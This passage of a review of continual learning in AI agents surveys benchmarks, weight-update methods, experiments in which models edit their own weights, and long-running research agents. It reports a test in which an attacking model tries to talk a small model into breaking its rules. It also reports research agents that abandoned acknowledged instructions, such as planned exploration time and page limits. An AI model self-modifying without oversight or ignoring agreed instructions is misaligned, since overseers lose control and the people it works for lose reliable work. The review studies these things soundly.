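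Most of the advantage from experience came from reaching a first working solution sooner. Kimi K3 reached one 9.2 minutes earlier with experience, and Sonnet 8.6 minutes earlier. When Qin and colleagues started the clock at the first working solution and subtracted that solution's score, the advantage became negative for every agent. There is therefore no sign that earlier projects made agents better at improving a solution once they had one.

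The evidence for the smaller search gains is weak. Most comparisons used a single pair of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol had three pairs, and its search gains varied by as much as 7.1 points, more than its average gain of 6.1. This variation matters less for Kimi and Sonnet because their gains are large.

A further experiment tested written lessons without the rest of the workspace. In a series about energy data, each project began with a new session, and agents could carry over only short cards they had written with claims, evidence and advice. Some agents got cards from their earlier energy projects, some got cards from an unrelated series and some got none. Compared with unrelated cards, relevant cards gave three of the four agents a better first solution but worse search scores. They gave Sonnet a worse first solution but better search scores.

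For Sonnet and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final solution about as much as relevant ones. The unrelated cards may have contained general advice about running experiments, which would be a small sign of a strategy carrying over. Or perhaps any structured prompt makes these agents more careful.

Experience sometimes hurt performance. Very specific cards kept Sonnet using a weaker kind of forecasting model. In other runs, agents overapplied a lesson about running code, or replaced a robust solution with one that only looked better on the development data. Experience was also less valuable when agents had more time, since a fresh agent can then rediscover what an experienced one remembers. In one series with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gains in search score and final result shrank as the time budget rose from 15 minutes to an hour.

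### Learning to ask better questions

*AHABENCH* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses mystery stories to test whether an agent learns a strategy that carries over from one story to the next. The agent reads an incomplete story and asks a partner, played by GPT-5.4, up to 20 questions to uncover the explanation. It goes through seven stories in a row. After each one, it sees the solution, its score and an example of a good series of questions, all of which stay in its context window. The solution to one story doesn't help with the next, but the agent might learn to check early whether an object is what it seems.

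The agent also gets a hint at the start of each story: the opening questions and answers from a good dialogue. The hint gets shorter with each story, and the seventh story has none. In a separate run, the agent gets the seventh story with no hint and no earlier stories. The gain from experience is the difference in the agent's performance on that story between the two runs.

Scores along the series are a misleading measure of learning here because the hint shrinks. This made Qwen 3.6 Plus's score fall from 86 on the first story to 37 on the last. Without the six earlier stories, it scored only 24 on the same final stories, so experience added 12.6 points.

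| Model | Score without earlier stories | Score after six stories | Gain and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 41.6 | 44.4 | +2.8 (−2.6 to +9.8) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 24.5 | 37.1 | +12.6 (+7.4 to +20.0) |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 32.2 | 36.3 | +4.1 (−0.8 to +9.8) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 22.4 | 18.5 | −3.8 (−22.5 to +4.3) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Thinking | 9.4 | 15.3 | +5.9 (−1.3 to +14.3) |

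Only Qwen's interval excludes zero. The others are wide because there are just seven stories, each in four languages, and Kimi's result is especially uncertain because fewer than half of its pairs of runs produced usable scores. Qwen's gain is evidence that experience can improve how a model with fixed weights approaches a new problem. The agent may not have learned by trial and error, though, because it also saw example dialogues and could have imitated them.

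A second part of the benchmark tests what an agent learns from a worked example. The agent attempts a mathematical programming problem, sees the correct answer and then tries the same kind of problem with new inputs. In one condition, it also gets an explanation and working code. Qwen solved 94% of the new problems in this condition and 6% when it saw only the answer. GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%, respectively.

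The code makes this a fairly easy test, because the agent can adapt an existing program instead of inventing one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the explanation and the code separately. Some of the gap also comes from attempts that ran out of time. But seeing only the answer to a related problem also helped. On problems that GPT-5.4 answered in every condition, it got 57% right with no example, 74% with only the answer and 96% with the full explanation and code. The answer doesn't reveal the method, but the agent can use it to check its own program.

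The third part has an agent run a vending-machine business for a simulated year. It has no comparison run without experience, so rising profits can't show how much the agent learned. But tracking profits over time shows changes that the final balance doesn't. Doubao ended the year $495 ahead on average, yet its balance averaged −$10 over the year. It kept trying to stock products that didn't fit the machine's small slots. In three of five runs it eventually adopted a workable approach, and in the other two it went bankrupt. By contrast, Kimi K2.6's earnings fell from $5.89 a day in the first three months to $2.86 in the last three as it waited more and restocked less.

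### Facts, strategies and people

The four benchmarks measure different achievements:

| Benchmark by | What it compares | What it mainly measures | Newest models include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | The same tasks with and without memory | Retained knowledge of one environment | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | One attempt, or two with feedback | Performance on long, connected jobs | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol |
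| Qin and colleagues | The same project with and without earlier projects | Reuse of code and research methods | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
| Cheng and colleagues | The same puzzle with and without earlier puzzles | Questioning strategy | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview |

AgentCL, a 2026 benchmark by Shu and colleagues, falls between tests of retained knowledge and tests of strategy. Qin and colleagues say its task series cover coding, research and reasoning, and test both memory and the ability to combine lessons from earlier tasks. Cheng and colleagues add that the tasks share partial solutions that an agent can reuse. They also mention PATH-Bench, which gives agents either helpful or interfering histories before a task to detect both the benefit and the harm of past experience.

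Agents seem to gain more from retained knowledge than from improved strategy. Sonnet captured 71% of its headroom in sales forecasting, where earlier years contain data it needs. On the mystery stories, where only the approach carries over, Qwen gained 12.6 points, or 17% of its headroom, and Gemini gained 2.8 points, or 5%. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but agents in the research projects likewise reused what they had and didn't get better at searching.

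However, the series may be too short to show a strategy forming. The mystery series has seven stories, and the research series have at most five projects. Harlow's monkeys did learn to learn, but they were still close to chance over their first eight problems.

Specialists wrote or checked many of the tasks, but none of the four measured how much people improve over the same series, such as from the first mystery to the seventh or from the first database question to the fortieth. A normalized gain of 25% means that three quarters of the possible improvement was left, but without human results for comparison, it can't be called weak by human standards.

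None of them tested GPT-6 Astra either, so it is unknown whether the model, which can work out a single unfamiliar game, can also improve across tasks. The research projects come closest to comparing model generations. Experience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's search score by twice as much as GPT-5.4's, but the difference is within the variation between repeated runs, and neither model's final solutions improved noticeably. Claude Opus 5 gained much less from experience than Sonnet 4.6, but scored almost ten points higher without any. Its solutions may already have been close to the best that noisy data allow, or it may have failed to use what it had kept. Harder projects would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

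## Changing the weights after deployment

None of the systems in the first evaluation of Continual Learning Bench updated its weights, so all their gains came from text. Researchers have also built systems that update their weights in response to what they read or do. This approach raises several problems that keeping notes in a file mostly avoids.

### What an update has to get right

Suppose the agent that encountered Error 14 could train itself overnight on the day's log. The log contains several rejected invoices and one that went through, but not the rule, and the agent may have changed two fields at once, which would make it harder to tell which change mattered. Some reinforcement learning methods deal with this by comparing many attempts at the same task. A deployed agent usually can't do that, because it can't pay the same invoice repeatedly to see what works. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin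 and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes that an agent gets only one attempt at each real situation.

The update also has to leave the agent's other abilities intact. Fallah and colleagues cite earlier work in which larger language models forgot more than smaller ones during repeated fine-tuning, so scale alone may not help.

The cost depends on how many separate weights each customer needs. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 54 gigabytes. Separate copies for 10,000 customers would take up 540 terabytes, and the developer could no longer serve all those customers with one model.

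Sharing one updated model among firms would save space but create a privacy problem, since information it learned from one firm's invoices might appear in an answer to another. That information would also be hard to remove later.

Finally, someone has to check that the new weights are better before the agent uses them. Detecting a small improvement takes many test problems. If the old and new versions get different results on 10% of the problems, about 4,000 problems are needed for a one-point improvement in accuracy to be twice its standard error, and a firm with one invoicing system is unlikely to have that many test invoices.

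### Training on text as it arrives

The easiest training signal to get is the text itself, because each word is the right answer to the question of what comes next. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) uses this signal to train a model while it reads. A standard transformer looks back over the whole context window, but this model compresses what it has read into its weights. In simplified form, after reading the stretch of text $x_i$, it takes a step

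$$\theta_i = \theta_{i-1} - \eta\,\nabla\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i),$$

where $\ell$ measures how badly it predicted that stretch. Ordinary training doesn't prepare weights for this, so the developers choose the starting weights $\theta_0$ to make the updates useful:

$$\min_{\theta_0}\ \sum_i \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i).$$

These are the same nested loops as in MAML.

The model's time per new token doesn't grow with the length of the text. At 128,000 tokens, it was 2.7 times faster than a transformer that attends to all previous tokens, and it predicted the text better. It kept its advantage as the text got longer, while other fast designs did worse.

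These results are about reading one long text, so the changed weights serve the same purpose as a context window. The changes would have to outlast the text to count as durable learning. The training signal may also be a poor fit for an agent's log. A model trained to predict the first day's log usefully learns that Error 14 follows the wrong order, but it also learns that the agent starts with the wrong order, which could lead it to repeat the mistake.

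### Models that write their own training data

A model could instead turn the log into better training data. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025) describes a system called SEAL that does this with "self-edits", which are pieces of text that contain new training data and sometimes settings such as the size of each update. For the invoicing system, a self-edit might contain the rule in three different wordings and the implication that an invoice showing Error 14 probably has its fields in the wrong order.

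SEAL learns to write self-edits through two nested loops. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage and writes several self-edits. The system fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each one, then asks that copy questions about the passage without showing it the passage. The outer loop trains the model to write more self-edits like the ones that led to better answers. This is close to the scheme in *Prosaic Continual Learning* for rewarding useful notes, except that SEAL trains the copy on the text instead of having the copy read it.

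On SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, the model's accuracy when answering without the passage rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, which eliminated about a fifth of its errors. SEAL's own training data also worked better than data written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model, which suggests that SEAL learned to write data suited to its own training. Training on the original passage alone barely helped, according to The Brighter Side of News' *MIT researchers teach AI models to learn from their own notes*, which identifies the model as Qwen2.5-7B.

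The outer loop takes a lot of compute, because judging each self-edit means training a model and then testing it. With 50 passages and five candidates for each, a single round would need 250 training runs. SEAL's self-edits are also limited in form. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that they can only supply data and settings to a fixed training procedure, although a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system.

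### Models that teach themselves from examples

The usual way to learn from a demonstration is to fine-tune the model to reproduce it. The demonstration may be quite unlike anything the model would have written, so this can disturb a lot of its existing behaviour. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the fact that the model can already learn from the demonstration in context. Their method has the same model play both teacher and student. The teacher sees the demonstration $c$ and the student doesn't. The student answers a question $x$ in its own words, and training moves its probabilities towards the teacher's. A common form of the loss is

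$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y \mid x, c)}\right].$$

Suppose the model enters the cost code first 20% of the time without help and 90% of the time after seeing a correct invoice. Training raises the unaided rate from 20% towards 90%. Where the demonstration doesn't affect what the model would write, training changes little.

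Shenfeld and colleagues report that their method achieves higher accuracy on new tasks than ordinary fine-tuning, with substantially less forgetting. One model also learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes these results more cautiously, as a claim of "near seamless continual learning". It also distinguishes the method from a related one called SDPO, in which the teacher receives feedback such as error messages instead of correct answers. SDPO would suit the invoicing agent better, since nobody gave it a correct invoice.

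Self-distillation is a direct way to move a lesson from the context window into the weights, which *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* expected to become practical. But the student can learn only what the teacher can already do with the example in its context. If the chess objection is right and no amount of reading lets a model play like a master, one round of self-distillation won't either. Repeated rounds might get further, because each improved student becomes the next teacher.

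### Limiting what an update can change

A cheaper approach is to freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. The most common kind is LoRA, or low-rank adaptation. It replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are much thinner matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a thickness of 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A developer can keep one such adapter per customer and delete it on request, although that deletes every lesson in it and not just one.

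A small adapter can still affect every answer, because $BA$ acts on every input to the matrix. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) tries to limit the change to the inputs it is meant for. It uses a network with memory layers, each containing many slots. Each input activates only a few slots, and the layer combines their contents. The method updates only the slots that the new material uses heavily and other text uses rarely.

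A small example shows why this limits forgetting. Suppose a question about the invoicing system activates slots A, B and C, and the layer adds up their values. The total is 0 and should be 3. The new material uses the three slots 60 times altogether, and the developer also knows how many of 1,000 other texts use each slot. A standard formula from search engines, TF-IDF, multiplies a slot's share of the new uses by the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the number of other texts that use it:

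| Slot | Uses in new material | Other texts using it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 1,000 | 0 |
| B | 20 | 500 | 0.23 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 0.77 |

Ordinary training would raise all three slots by 1. The invoicing answer would then be right, but the layer's output would also change for all 1,000 other texts, by an average of

$$\frac{1{,}000 + 500 + 10}{1{,}000} = 1.51.$$

If training can change only C, the slot with the highest score, it has to raise C by 3. The invoicing answer is just as good, but only the 10 other texts that use C are affected, so the average change across all 1,000 is 0.03. The limit doesn't help those 10, because their output moves by 3, and ordinary training would have moved it by 2 or 3. Limiting the update therefore reduces the overall damage but concentrates it in the few texts that use C.

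On factual questions, the sparse method caused less forgetting for a given amount of learning than LoRA or training all the weights. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models, so the method doesn't require training a model from scratch. Updating only selected slots again caused little forgetting, whereas training all the weights taught the model little and badly damaged its performance on reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The best way to choose slots varied by task.

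This approach seems well suited to facts, because a fact about one supplier should affect few other answers. It may be less suited to a habit such as changing one field at a time, because a useful habit should affect many answers, and the slots that matter for it may be the ones the method avoids.

### Turning a document into an adapter

Training a separate adapter for each document still takes time. *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026) trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, to do the job in one step. The hypernetwork $H$ reads a document $c$ and outputs an adapter for the frozen model:

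$$\theta_c = \theta + H(c).$$

It learns to do this from a large collection of documents, questions and answers. A new document then needs only one run of the hypernetwork, and the model can answer questions about the document without having it in the context window.

*Internalizer* (2026) applies the idea to DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion weights, about twenty times as many as the largest model targeted in earlier work of this kind. With an adapter made from an unseen document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted the document's next token correctly 84.9% of the time, about 22 percentage points more often than without the adapter. The model was given the correct preceding tokens at every step, which makes this test easier than reciting the document. If the errors were independent, the model would recite a 20-token sentence without a mistake about 4% of the time.

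A model may also be able to predict the text of a manual without being able to use it. *Internalizer* presents the hypernetwork as a basis for further training and leaves tests on real tasks to future work. The method has the same weakness as notes, because someone has to write a useful document about the agent's experience before the hypernetwork can turn it into weights.

### Learning during use

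Fallah and colleagues' system, continual learning as a service (CLaaS), learns from an agent's own attempts. The agent sends its requests to a model in the usual way, so connecting it takes one changed line of code. In the background, the system repeats a cycle:

1. Save each attempt and its reward in a buffer.
2. When the buffer contains enough attempts, draw a random batch and use it to update a LoRA adapter.
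3. Load the new adapter into the running model.
4. Keep each attempt for a limited number of further updates, then discard it.

The buffer provides the replay that language models normally lack after deployment, and it makes better use of limited experience because one attempt can contribute to many updates. But old attempts become misleading as the model changes. The training rule partly corrects for this by comparing each token's current probability with its probability when the agent produced it. Once a token from a successful attempt has become, say, 20% more likely, that attempt stops raising its probability.

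Fallah and colleagues tested the system with Qwen3-8B, a small model. It had to follow complicated rules while another model sent it messages meant to persuade it to break them. The attacking model adapted as Qwen3-8B improved. The test used 100 scenarios in five batches of 20, and the researchers saved a copy of the weights after each batch. One GPU ran the model while another trained it.

| Method | Success on batches not yet seen | Success lost on earlier batches | Final success on all batches |
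|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0% | 8.3 points | 43.9% |
| PPO | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| SDPO | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

The last three rows show different ways of updating the weights. SDPO, the form of self-distillation that uses written feedback, did far better than the two that use only a reward. With REINFORCE++, keeping attempts in the replay buffer for longer improved results up to 25 updates, but results became unstable at 50.

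This comes close to the comparison that would help settle the dispute between Patel and his critics, because the same model learns from the same kind of experience both through weight updates and in context. The weight updates performed much better, but the in-context version was a weak baseline because it scored slightly below the model with no adaptation. Larger models can gain a lot from earlier experience in context, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did in Continual Learning Bench.

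The low forgetting figure measures only how well the model still handled earlier attacks of the same general kind. It doesn't show whether the model had become worse at other tasks, such as programming. The 61.2% on unseen batches is more impressive because it shows that what the model learned carried over to new scenarios.

### GPT-6 Astra edits a small model

In November 2026, two groups of researchers had language models write code that changed a model's weights without any training. Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT described the first experiment in a blog post, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave GPT-6 Astra access to the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model with about 800 million weights that often repeats itself until it reaches its token limit. In an initial test, 85 of Qwen's 96 answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, according to IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*.

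Astra could inspect the weights with Python and had up to 50 rounds of running the small model on practice problems. It traced the repetition to a pattern that two layers were writing into the model's internal state, and weakened that pattern by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total. The session took about 20 hours, according to Инк. The results were:

| Test of the small model | Before | After |
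|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, harder maths problems | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K, school maths problems | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| Maths answers cut off at the limit | 93% | 33.1% |

The share of maths answers cut off before they were finished fell by 60 percentage points, while accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 40. Finishing more answers could therefore account for the whole gain, without the small model having learned any new maths. A second experiment supports this explanation. Gemma 3 270M seldom repeats itself, and Astra could raise its MATH-500 score only from 6.8% to 7.7%.

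The edited models are thousands of times smaller than Astra, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains*. The article quotes the Oxford researcher Fazl Barez, who thinks Astra could probably do this only because its training included experiments in which people had done the same thing.

### A model edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) did without the stronger model. They gave Qwen3.5-27B access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a Python session that blocked training code. The model could run itself up to 20 times per session, either to read its internal state or to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems.

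In one session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its answers reached the limit, set at 4,096 tokens for that session, but that 96% of the ones it finished were right. It took its average internal state over 20 finished answers and over 20 unfinished ones, and calculated the direction $u$ from one to the other. Its first few edits made things worse. It then reduced what layer 8 wrote along that direction by 5%:

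$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W.$$

If the layer had been writing 2.0 in that direction, it now wrote 1.9. Accuracy in the model's own tests rose from 22.4% to 29.6%. On 490 new problems, it rose only from 57.2% to 58.3%, which just met the researchers' threshold for significance. The gain in the model's own tests was larger partly because the model had chosen the edit using some of the same practice problems. Answers to the new problems could also run to 16,384 tokens, so fewer were left unfinished for the edit to fix.

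As a safeguard, Fan and colleagues then had the software test an edit once on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In eight such sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five times. The best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8%, another added 4.0 points and the third brought no significant gain. The best edit made a single change across all the model's linear-attention layers, to a setting that helps determine how quickly information about earlier text fades. It too mainly reduced the number of unfinished answers.

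The paper describes accuracy as only rising over the eight sessions, but this doesn't show that one edit helped the model find the next. Every session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one. If the sessions were otherwise independent, three results would come out in rising order one time in six by chance. There is still good evidence that the model found a useful edit to its own weights.

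### How much does size matter?

Fan and colleagues also claim that this ability emerges with scale. The model with 2 billion weights made no edit. The models with 4 billion and 9 billion both added random noise to their weights. The 4-billion model broke itself in testing and withdrew its changes, while the 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The comparison is uneven because the larger model's successful first edit came from a session with the shorter token limit, which left time for more tests. With the same limit as the others, it withdrew its edit, so none of the four sizes improved itself under the same conditions. The larger model was still usefully better at detecting failed edits, but each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights.

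In a second task, the model had to repair a damaged copy of itself. The researchers had replaced eight rows of one matrix with strong noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model, told only that some values were corrupted, found a weight 1,397 times the typical size for its matrix and capped the extreme values. This raised the copy's accuracy to 33.0%. The model had correctly identified the damaged matrix but also capped values in 19 undamaged ones. If it had changed only the damaged matrix, accuracy would have reached 55.0%. On image problems, the repaired copy regained 83% of the original model's accuracy.

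The damage was unusually easy to spot, since weaker noise in the same rows hardly affected accuracy. But it shows that changing a small number of weights can have a large effect. The size of the effect depends on how many answers rely on those weights, as with slots A and C.

The result also needs independent replication. *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), produced by The Rio Times' automated newsroom, found none by 26 November.

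### Facts, skills and ways of learning

A weight update can teach the clerk's rule about cost codes, her skill at entering invoices or her habit of testing one field at a time. The evidence is much better for the first two:

| Method | What changed | What the experiments support |
|---|---|---|
| Test-time training | Prediction of a long text | Use of what the model has just read |
| SEAL | Answers about a passage no longer in view | Facts |
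| Sparse memory finetuning | Answers to factual questions | Facts, with less forgetting |
| *Internalizer* | Prediction of a document's words | Recall, but not yet use |
| Shenfeld and colleagues' self-distillation | Performance after demonstrations | Facts and skills |
| CLaaS | Resistance to new attacks | One skill that carries over to similar cases |
| Fan and colleagues' self-editing | Fewer unfinished answers | Repair of a fault |

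Some of these systems have been trained to learn better. SEAL's outer loop improves the model's ability to write its own training data, and the outer loop in test-time training finds weights that let the model learn well from text. As with AdA, both improvements came from training on tasks that researchers had chosen, not from experience after deployment.

Fan and colleagues suggest letting an edited model run the next session on itself, which they could do with their existing set-up. If the edited model found better edits than the original could with the same number of tests, its experience would have improved how it learns. None of the results so far shows an agent becoming better at unfamiliar jobs because its weights changed during earlier ones.

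### Individual updates and periodic retraining

Commercial use lags well behind these experiments. Fallah and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that current methods of adaptation depend mainly on context. The memory features that Anthropic and OpenAI document for Claude, Claude Code and ChatGPT also rely on context, by saving text or searching past chats. A company could be privately updating a frontier product's weights from one customer's use, but an assistant's ability to remember something isn't evidence of that.

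In periodic retraining, a developer instead collects records from many users, trains a new version of the model, tests it and releases it to everyone. Cursor's updates work roughly this way, as Javed describes them. Periodic retraining spreads the cost over all users and gives the developer enough data to check the new version properly. It can teach a model habits that help at most firms, such as reading an error message before trying again.

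It is much worse at teaching what is true at only one firm. The clerk's first employer needs the cost code at the start of an invoice, and her second needs it at the end. A shared model trained on records from both gets contradictory examples unless the records also say which firm each invoice came from. Separate adapters could keep the two rules apart, but each firm's update would need its own test before use, with far fewer invoices to test it on.

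## What long-running agents do in practice

Developers and researchers now run agents for days at a time, often correcting them along the way. If a job succeeds, the agent, its files and its supervisors were together good enough to do it, whether or not the agent learned anything.

### What a time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how long a task an agent can handle comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks lasting from a second to 30 hours and ran models on the same tasks. For each model they fitted a curve. If people need time $t$ for a task, the model's chance of success is

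$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For o3, a leading model of early 2025, $h$ was about 110 minutes. These are minutes of human work, so the model's own running time could be quite different.

METR (2026) gives the same relationship the other way round, as the task length at which a model succeeds with probability $p$:

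$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

In the 2025 paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A $\beta$ of 0.86 gives a ratio of five, so a model with a 50% horizon of 110 minutes would succeed on 80% of 22-minute tasks and about 93% of five-minute tasks.

A time horizon measures a model's ability to complete tasks, and a model can have a long one without using what it learned on one task to help with the next. When a new model has a longer horizon than its predecessor, the developer has changed the weights. Kwa and colleagues also read 63 failed runs, which provide some evidence about adaptation within a task. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by o1, whose failures came from harder tasks. However, o1 gave up too early more often, in 16 runs compared with 8 for GPT-4.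 So newer models got better at using feedback, but through training, not through GPT-4's experience on tasks.

The tasks are also self-contained by design. Kwa and colleagues define context as information that experienced employees use but that is not in the task description and that most outside experts don't know. For example, a software package's maintainer may remember a similar bug from last year. METR's tasks require much less context than typical mid-project work, and METR (2026) lists this among the ways its benchmarks differ from the real world. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* suggests thinking of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. In the invoicing example, this means comparing the agent with the clerk on her first morning, before she has learned anything about the system.

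### What accumulated context is worth to people

METR also measured how much context helps people, using five issues from one of its own code repositories. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix them than the repository's maintainers. In one issue, a script crashed because it couldn't find a file. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and both fixes were usable as written. Another issue was little more than one sentence noting that a statistical procedure didn't reweight its data. It took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's version still needed changes.

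Kwa and colleagues ran three models, all now long out of date, on the same issues. The models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. What a horizon means therefore depends heavily on whose times are used. The file issue took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81. On the curve above, a model with a 110-minute horizon has a 93% chance of completing a five-minute task and a 57% chance on an 81-minute one.

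The factor of 5 to 18 is only a rough estimate of how much context helps. It comes from a handful of issues in one repository, and the contractors and maintainers may have differed in skill. Nobody followed a contractor until that contractor knew the code as well as a maintainer. Some of the time may also have gone to overhead, since people attempting METR's shorter benchmark tasks spent 25% to 75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit.

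Still, suppose the contractor's 76 extra minutes on the file issue were all spent getting to know the repository, and that this only has to happen once. Over 20 similar issues, the contractor's average would fall to

$$\frac{81 + 19 \times 5}{20} = 8.8 \text{ minutes}.$$

An agent that forgets everything between issues has to learn the repository from scratch for each of the 20 issues. This may not take long, because a model can read code far faster than a person can. But the agent can't recover information that nobody wrote down, such as whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch to a thorough repair. Kwa and colleagues count this information as context too.

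They suggest that a model with a one-month horizon might be able to pick up context the way a new employee does, because new hires start to become useful after about a month. That seems plausible within a single month-long job, but a longer horizon wouldn't show whether the model would still have that context for its next job.

### Agents that extend their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on programming problems in which they repeatedly extend their own code. Each of the 36 problems has three to eight stages, called checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first writes a tool that searches Python code for text. The tool then has to support JavaScript and C++, search by the structure of the code, automatically fix what it finds and handle three more languages. An agent that ties its first version closely to Python will have a lot to rewrite.

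At each checkpoint, a new session starts with only the new requirements and the code so far. The code is therefore the agent's only record of its earlier sessions.

No agent passed all the checkpoints of any problem. The best agent, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. Excluding tests carried over from earlier checkpoints raises this to 28.1%, so earlier mistakes explain much of its low score, but not all.

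To measure how the code changed, Orlanski and colleagues define structural erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. Each function $f$ gets a mass,

$$\text{mass}(f) = CC(f) \times \sqrt{\text{lines}(f)},$$

where $CC$ counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of total mass in functions whose $CC$ is above 10. For example, three functions with a $CC$ of 5 and 25 lines each have a mass of 25 apiece, and erosion is zero. If an agent adds a feature by patching it into one of them, so that the function grows to 36 lines with a $CC$ of 12, its mass becomes 72 and erosion jumps to 72/122, or 59%.

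Erosion rose over the course of the problem in 77% of runs. In one run, the main function Claude Opus 4.7 wrote grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches and never moved the shared logic into a separate function. Verbosity, the share of lines that are duplicated or match a list of wasteful patterns, rose in 75.5% of runs.

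Orlanski and colleagues compared this with the histories of 473 open-source projects. Erosion rose in only 53% of those, and typically about a fifth as fast per step. The steps aren't equivalent, though, because an agent's checkpoint adds a major feature to a small new program, while the human projects include mature ones with up to two million lines. Erosion was also higher in the agents' code (0.68, compared with 0.34 for people). That comparison has the same problem, but the difference is large enough to suggest that agents write more tangled code.

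The drop in performance at later checkpoints is harder to interpret. Agents passed the core tests at 64.6% of checkpoints at the start of a problem and 35.5% at the end. Bad code from earlier sessions could explain this, but the later requirements may also be harder, and an agent that crashes scores zero for the rest of the problem. Giving some agents a clean version of the code at the last checkpoint would show how much the code from earlier sessions lowers scores there.

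A prompt that listed bad habits to avoid cut GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. With such prompts, the code started out cleaner but generally still got worse from one checkpoint to the next. GPT-5.5 also passed all tests at fewer checkpoints with these prompts, 9.2% instead of 14.8%.

*SlopCodeBench* mostly measures ability, because the agents had little chance to learn. The tests were hidden and each session started without the earlier conversation, so an agent at the fifth checkpoint never found out, as a programmer maintaining her own code usually would, that a shortcut at the first had caused its trouble. The benchmark also shows that agents leave poor code for their later sessions, which is a problem for durable learning that relies on saved files. If agents received a report after each problem on what had gone wrong, the 36 problems could also test whether their designs improve.

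### Six days on a research question

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which feedback was plentiful. The team took a central question from each of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about detecting shifts in the data given to a model that works with tables. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use to write its own paper, which the original authors then graded.

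The authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering themselves, except that the researchers had to patch one bug in the harness. The agents also reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments.

In the logs, agents adapted well to small setbacks and badly to large ones. When a result in the data-shift project seemed to reverse the agent's main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. In the personas project, the agent tested a rival method on equal terms and gave up its main claim when the rival performed better. But the data-shift agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a seventh, though it had more than 100 hours left. Instead, it wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had been looking for could work.

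Other models reviewed the drafts throughout. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. This is evidence about learning within a task, since the relevant criticism was in the context window and the overall plan stayed the same.

The agents also lost track of instructions they had acknowledged at the start. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five, and both papers exceeded the page limit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to compaction, which would make it a failure to retain information rather than a failure of judgement.

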